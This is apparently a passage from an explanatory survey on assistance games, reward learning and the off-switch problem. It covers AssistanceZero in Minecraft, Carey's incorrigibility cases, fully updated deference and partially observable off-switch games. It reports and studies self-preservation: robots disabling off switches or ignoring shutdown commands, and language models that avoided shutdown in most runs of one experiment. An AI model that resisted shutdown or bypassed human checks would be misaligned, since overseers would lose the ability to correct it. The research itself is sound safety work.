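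The plan works even if the owner might not get to the invoice. If there is a 60% chance of seeing the name in time, the robot can prepare first and ask only if necessary, which averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Shah's own example is a robot baking a pie for someone who is still at the office. It makes the crust, which is the same for apple, blueberry and cherry, and asks about the filling when the person gets home.

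The same calculation determines whether a question is worth asking. If the robot believes with probability $p$ that the parcel is for the bakery, going there earns $10p$ on average and asking earns 9, so it should ask only if $p$ is below 0.9. After seeing the cake box, it is 95% sure, and asking would lose 0.5 on average. A module built only to learn the reward has no such limit. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat, then what colour they would paint the house, and finally where they would want to hide if aliens landed. Every answer gives information about the owner's preferences, but a robot that takes its own plans into account can postpone the last question until a landing seems likely.

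An assistance game also lets the robot learn from what people do while it works. If someone starts to gather ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch a mixing bowl immediately. A robot using ordinary IRL would watch the person make the whole pie and help only next time. Even the state of a room can be evidence of what people want. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, observes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care not to break it. But a robot that only maximised a reward inferred this way would tend to leave everything as it was. In an assistance game, the state of the room provides only a starting belief, which later evidence can change.

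Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all the communication happens before any of the action. Alternating between learning and acting, say ten steps of each at a time, does not give the same benefits as a single policy if the two modules remain separate. The planning module still chooses actions as if nothing more will be learned about the reward, and the learning module still chooses questions without taking into account which answers the plan will need.

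The argument is about how a finished system behaves, not how developers train it. Shah points out that developers could use human feedback to train a system to behave as if it were in an assistance game. The argument also compares ideal agents, and it doesn't establish that anyone can build them, since an exact solution has to track a probability for every possible reward function.

### Two-stage methods that ask questions

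Assistance games compare less favourably with two-stage methods that can ask questions, as many can. In the delivery example, a robot that learns the address by asking and then optimises for the answer earns 9. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot can show a person two possible actions during a task and ask which is better. It chooses what to ask, and when, to maximise the expected value of the answer.

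One version of *PACT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a household robot to decide when to ask a question. The robot earns 1 if it is right to act without asking and −1 if it should have asked. A necessary question earns $1-c$ and an unnecessary one $-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for asking. If the robot is right to skip the question with probability $p$, skipping it earns $2p-1$ on average and asking earns $1-p-c$. At $c = 0.2$, the robot should therefore ask whenever $p$ is below 0.6. This rule is simple to train, but the penalty for wrongly skipping a question is always 1, whether the robot then brings the wrong cup or the wrong medicine. In an assistance game, the value of asking depends on how much a mistake could harm the person.

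A planner can also prepare for a reward that is not yet known. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant that has to act for some time before it learns the true reward. Until then, its best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. An engineer could give a planner this objective without also making it learn the reward. In the delivery example, the planner would load the parcel and wait, earning the full 10 if the name appeared in time.

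The benefits that Shah and colleagues describe thus come from planning with future learning in mind. Plain IRL lacks this, but engineers can add much of it to a system with separate modules if each module has access to the other's predictions.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with ten or fewer possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible rewards. A person builds a house in Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. The players share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal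 and −1 for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a fixed model of the human that had been trained to imitate recorded players. This failed, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Placing a block with probability $p$ of being right gives an expected reward of $2p-1$, so a guess that is more likely to be wrong than right loses reward on average, and most guesses early in training are wrong. The reward signal was also noisy, because the shared reward depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

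Changes to the training helped a little. The best version of PPO received a reward only for its own actions and had an extra incentive to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because an assistant that receives no reward for the human's work may gain by getting in the human's way.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs. Two, like AlphaZero's, suggest promising actions and estimate future reward. The other two predict the human's next action and the type of block that belongs in each cell.

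In each simulated step of the search, the algorithm tries an assistant action and draws a human action from its predictions. It adds both to the history and predicts the house again in the light of them. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\;\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history before the two actions and $h'$ the history after them. The search therefore takes into account what the assistant would learn from the human's next moves. Training adjusts the first two outputs to match the results of the search and the rewards received, and the other two to predict the human's actions and the true house. The algorithm was tested on 1,000 houses it had not seen in training:

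| Assistant | Share of house finished by both | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during the test. The assistant contributed nothing without a memory of the human's earlier actions.

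AssistanceZero succeeds by separating prediction from action, although advocates of assistance games often argue against separation. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both to predict and to act from one noisy signal. Their network learns to predict the house using the actual house as its training target, which is a much clearer signal. Unlike a two-stage method, AssistanceZero keeps predicting throughout the game, and its planner accounts for these later predictions. The agent's only objective is the shared reward, and it predicts the house only to help maximise that reward.

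The choice of human model also mattered. Models trained purely by reinforcement learning built houses faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly. Imitation models predicted well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a human model that combined the two methods by starting a search for reward from the imitation model's suggestions. When this combined model simulated the human, AssistanceZero reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict human builders and then fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper reduced them only to 241.

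After a practice round, sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between people. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several noticed that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall one block too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

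These results show that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but not that they are better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, because it is hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak comparison, since its examples of expert help came from only nine recorded sessions. The training process could score each block perfectly because it had access to the exact plan of every house, but nobody can write down such a plan for most human goals.

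Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge knows the real task. But it could still gain by exploiting the judge's errors, as it could with any other learned reward. Hidden tests for programming tasks would be a more reliable judge, to the extent that they cover what the user wants.

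### Algorithms with guarantees

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. In July 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, ICML 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simplified game. In each of the game's $T$ rounds, the human sees the current preference $\theta$ and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change between rounds.

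Assistance regret measures success by comparing the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Even finding that pair is difficult, since with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs to consider.

The problem becomes easier if we think of the assistant's policy as a menu of human actions, each paired with the assistant's response. Every action appears at most once, and the human picks the best entry for their preference. A longer menu is better, but each added entry helps less than it would have helped a shorter menu. Mathematicians call this submodularity, and for problems of this kind, efficient methods achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised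 algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in the class NP, which few experts believe.

The players also have to coordinate without a common plan. To do this, the human's algorithm computes a good pair of policies from past preferences and rarely changes it, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly to each change. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% level then grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human's actions specify a policy for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes 4 times as many rounds.

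The simplifications matter for using these algorithms in practice. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game never does. Nothing carries over from one round to the next, so the assistant cannot prepare for several goals at once. The preferences also cannot react to what the assistant has done, and the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real users won't do.

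### Why the approach has spread slowly

Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student at Berkeley, later judged that they had never gained much traction. Chan thought they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory either.

In the slot-machine experiments by Chan and colleagues, the human was still learning which arm was best, so the robot's belief had to cover what the person might have concluded so far as well as which arm was really best. There were too many possibilities for exact methods, so the group trained a neural network with PPO and let it learn its own way of remembering the past. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks the main insight is correct, that a robot can do harm by ignoring a person's learning. But the experiments did not address how to build that insight into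 a practical algorithm, and Chan thinks a simple application with real human data would have been more valuable than most of the theorems.

AssistanceZero answers part of this criticism, since it handled a very large space of goals and helped real people. Its results also support Chan's point about difficulty, because the PPO training that worked for four slot machines failed completely in Minecraft. Shah told TalkRL that it would still be important for AI systems to reason in this integrated way, but that he had no plans to continue the technical research.

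### Helping without inferring a reward

Another kind of assistance does not use the person's reward. *AvE* (2020) and its successors aim to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens next. *AvE* adds a bonus for the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has. It estimates empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states vary, which is hard in complex environments.

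*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces this with a measure that an assistant can learn from ordinary experience:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^H,\pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s^+$ is a state drawn at random from the future, with nearer times more likely, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the human's present action reveals about that state. Suppose the owner comes to a fork and turns left or right equally often. If snow blocks both roads, the owner ends up in the same place either way, and the mutual information is 0. If the robot clears the snow, the choice of road determines where the owner goes and the mutual information rises to 1 bit, so the robot has helped without knowing where the owner wanted to go.

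The square of the human's average reward has a lower bound that rises with empowerment, provided that the human is Boltzmann-rational, every state is reachable, the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states, and the horizon is long enough. In experiments, the method did better than earlier ones at helping a simulated person past obstacles in a grid, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

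The guarantee covers an average over many possible goals, so it may not apply to a particular person. Empowerment also measures only how much influence someone has, not whether they want it. If the robot carried the owner's glasses on an unsteady tray, a slight nudge from the owner would have a large effect on the future, but the owner wouldn't want that influence.

The measure is the same whether the robot always obeys or always does the opposite. If the owner points to the bakery or the chemist and the robot always goes where the owner points, the gesture carries 1 bit of information about the destination. It carries just as much if the robot always goes to the other address. The rational human in the theorem would learn to point to the wrong address, but if an owner kept pointing to the intended one, every parcel would go to the wrong place.

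## When uncertainty about the reward makes a machine accept correction

The strongest safety argument against completely separating reward learning from optimisation is that the separation can remove a machine's reason to let people stop it. A machine that optimises a single finished reward has nothing more to learn about what its owner wants, so an attempt to stop it gives it no reason to change its plan. If it were still uncertain about the reward, it could treat the attempt as evidence that the plan is bad.

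### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a very small assistance game. A robot has a plan whose value to a human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

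A rational human lets the plan go ahead only if $U$ is at least 0, so waiting earns $\max(U,0)$. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot's expected gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

This is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0 for every possible $U$. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad, even if it is nearly sure that the plan is good.

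Suppose the delivery robot plans to cut across its owner's lawn. It assigns probability 0.8 to the owner welcoming the time saved, which would make the plan worth 10, and probability 0.2 to the owner hating the tyre marks, which would make it worth −20. Acting at once earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for the owner's decision earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the owner would stop the robot if they objected to the tyre marks.

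A robot that keeps only the likelier estimate treats the plan as worth exactly 10. Acting and waiting then both appear to earn 10, so the robot gains nothing by leaving its switch intact. If it also thinks the owner might press the switch by mistake, it prefers to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot certain about the reward, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

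### Owners who make mistakes

If the owner judges the plan wrongly with probability $e$, waiting earns 0.8 × 10 × (1 − $e$) − 0.2 × 20 × $e$, or $8 - 12e$. The gain over acting is $4 - 12e$, which reaches zero at $e = 1/3$. If the owner is wrong more often than that, blocking good plans loses more than blocking bad ones saves.

For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

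$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow $U$. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling happened at random, as when lightning cuts the power. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's decisions would be little evidence of whether the car was right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the study of the game to other kinds of human irrationality.

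The tolerance for mistakes can be much lower than a third. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for a user called Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If her answer is misleading with probability $e$, asking yields $40.5 - 41e$, which is less than 40 once $e$ exceeds about 1.2%. An error rate of that size is easy to imagine, because people mishear each other and sometimes lie about their preferences or deceive themselves.

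Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant is willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel even if she refused. The theorem that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off applies to an agent that listens and then decides for itself, but deferring also requires the agent to obey.

### What a two-stage method would have to pass on

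A two-stage method throws away the incentive to wait when its first stage returns one reward function. Bayesian IRL returns a distribution, but passing that on is not enough, because a robot that expects to learn nothing more simply maximises the average reward, as in the paperclip example. The planner must therefore also know that the owner's decision depends on $U$. The table applies this to the lawn, with an owner who is wrong 10% of the time:

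| What the planner works with | Expected value of acting | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest value only | 10 | 9 |
| The average value only | 4 | 3.6 |
| The full distribution, with the switch treated as a random event | 4 | 3.0 |
| The full distribution and a model of how the owner decides | 4 | 6.8 |

Only the planner in the last row waits. A pessimistic planner, which uses the lowest plausible value, would abandon the plan and miss what it could have gained by asking.

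Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied a two-stage version. Their robot first learns a person's tastes from comparisons, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter, and produces a probability distribution over utility functions. It then decides whether to introduce a new recipe, keep the old one or defer to the person. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, robots that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, while robots that kept the distribution sometimes did. Approximations of the distribution that needed less computation led to much the same decisions as the most accurate calculation.

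A two-stage method can therefore keep the benefit if its second stage receives both the distribution over rewards and the behavioural model, and if the resulting policy can respond to what the owner does. The second stage then solves an assistance game, using the first stage's output as its starting belief. A standard RLHF reward model isn't enough for this because it gives each response a single score instead of a distribution.

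A robot also defers only if the penalty for asking is small enough. In the lawn example, the robot acts without asking if the penalty for interrupting the owner is more than 4, even when the owner is perfectly reliable. Benavoli and colleagues show that when communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to wait, but it would also make the robot worse at choosing which plan to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from.

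### When the robot's own model is wrong

The robot's incentive to wait depends on its beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose that in the lawn example its prior probability for the good case is 0.98, when it should be 0.8. The robot calculates that acting earns 9.4 and waiting earns $9.8 - 10.2e$, where $e$ is the owner's error rate, so it stops deferring once $e$ exceeds about 4%. If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the robot drives across the lawn and earns 4 on average, when waiting would have earned 7.4.

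In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which the incentive to accept correction disappears. In one, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates the value as $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it rates the risky option higher for both values, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ can change its choice. The robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, and the result is then −50. Even if the best option is chosen in every other case, the average result is −1.05.

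Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot expects to earn 2 or 54 by continuing and 0 by shutting down, so it ignores the command. Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. The human can then ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This approach earns 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command fails if the robot can find a route on which nobody can give the command, because a faulty robot will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the command leaves the robot with slightly less reward than accepting it, but fails if avoidance brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare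 parts from the dismantled switch.

Carey notes that an incorrect prior can cause the same failures as a sign error, and concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers have verified. Neth makes a related criticism. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the right reward. But if human signals can mislead the machine, designers have to write down a good prior instead, which may be just as hard.

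### When the machine has nothing more to learn

Even a correctly programmed machine may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the lawn example, suppose the robot could discover the owner's real view by reading old messages, but doing so reduced its payoff by $c$. It would then earn $8 - c$, compared with 6.8 for deferring to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time. It would therefore disable the switch whenever $c$ was below 1.2.

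Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can about human preferences has no further reason to defer, and one that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can act on its conclusions later. If some uncertainty remains that no observation can settle, the machine optimises the average of the remaining possibilities, as it would a fixed reward. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

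Defenders reply that a machine can safely stop deferring if its prior includes the true reward and its model of people is accurate, because it would do so only once it had correctly worked out what people want, and overriding it would then make them worse off. On this view, the real problem is a bad prior, which threatens any method of learning values. The reply is correct under those assumptions, but people want an off switch mainly to protect against errors such as a bad prior. The results on partial identifiability and misspecification make it hard to be confident that a machine's final conclusion would be right. Uncertainty about the reward can make a machine easier to correct while it is learning, but it doesn't remove the need for a good prior.

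*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the conditions for deference: the machine must have well-calibrated uncertainty, regard human interventions as informative, and have no better source of the same information. Designers can try to arrange the last condition, for example by limiting what a machine can observe before it has to ask, but a machine that learns less about its user is also less useful.

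### When each side knows something different

The human in the original game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when each side has information the other lacks. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

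| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person must answer without knowing which code the assistant has. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Always asking is worth 1 on average.

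The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The person can then infer from any question that the code is for version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should sometimes bypass the switch. If the assistant could say which code it had, always asking would earn 2.

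In general, a side that knows everything the other side knows can safely make every decision. An assistant can therefore always defer if the person has seen everything it has, or if it can report all of its observations. But Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may defer less when the person gets only somewhat better information, or when the assistant can send only a few more messages. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant's best policy is always to ask when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the full number, the best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. This raises the average value from 1 to 1.33, whereas always asking would give only 1.17. Better information also reduces deference in some cases where the person infers nothing from being asked, so the effect doesn't depend on the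 assistant using questions to signal what it knows.

In these examples, the person gains on average from the assistant's independence. But a person who sees less than the assistant may be unable to tell a helpful bypass from one caused by a faulty reward. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will respect the need for shutdown under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for a shutdown when the agent's plan is better.

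### Redirecting a robot with one action

People may also want to redirect a machine without stopping it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) studies when one human action can be enough to do this. In its example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked. The person adds a third, then the robot adds a fourth. Placing both new blocks at the side makes a wide shape, while placing one at the side and one on top, in either order, makes a tall one.

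A robot using ordinary IRL interprets the person's move as if the person were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is $b$, then after seeing a block placed at the side it is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

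With $b = 0.2$, this is only a third, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape, so whenever $b$ is below a third, someone who wants the wide shape can't get it. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise it, because placing a block at the side is a perfectly rational start for either shape.

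Their alternative, which they call a pragmatic robot, assumes that the person has considered how an ordinary IRL robot would respond. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because this rules out the wide shape and makes the robot more likely to respond correctly. At $b = 0.2$, with a simulated robot that sometimes makes mistakes, starting on top scores 1.76 out of 2 on average, compared with 1.32 for starting at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the wide shape, and completes that shape for any $b$ above zero.

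The guarantee covers what Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable games, in which every goal has at least one action that identifies it and that people lose nothing by choosing. A single round of reasoning from the ordinary IRL solution then finds an optimal pair of policies about as quickly as if the goal had been known, so IRL can remain a component of the method. The guarantee does not cover games in which the same action is best for several goals.

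The guarantee also assumes an almost perfectly rational person. If someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side out of habit, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape, whereas the ordinary robot with $b = 0.2$ would have built the right one. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do. Their tests used a mathematical model of the person, so they don't show whether real users would choose the informative action.

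### How much depends on the game's assumptions

Neth also questions whether machines will value information as the game requires. The argument assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse free information because the information might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so real machines will approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly can face situations in which it expects to do better by not learning.

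*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A machine in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it must assume that the person has one. If values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, the utility function the machine is trying to learn doesn't exist. Spizzirri accepts that assistance games still improve on a fixed target. Benavoli and colleagues address part of the objection with a version in which the person has several utility functions and some options can't be ranked. Their conclusions hardly change, and they expect the machine to defer more often because several functions are harder to learn than one. However, the machine still assumes that it knows which kinds of function to consider.

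Other proposals make deference less dependent on uncertainty about the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observed game but adds separate safety objectives, including a penalty for any early move that permanently removes future options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but also requires an agent's preferences about being shut down to be independent of its other preferences. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference directly and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. This might produce a stable habit of accepting correction, if the habit carries over to situations unlike those in training.

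A fixed reward can also include a preference for complying with requests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. So the general argument that machines will resist shutdown because it interferes with their goals needs further assumptions about what those goals are and how the machine weighs them. Carey's examples show that such a preference can be hard to specify well, but not that it is impossible. Thorstad also argues that many technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, so it matters how likely resistance is.

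The most detailed experiment that Thorstad discusses, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and continued the task in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a separate test by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Clear instructions changed these models' behaviour without any training to represent uncertainty about a human's reward. But the task was harmless, so we can infer little from the results about whether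 a model would accept correction when it had a strong reason to continue.
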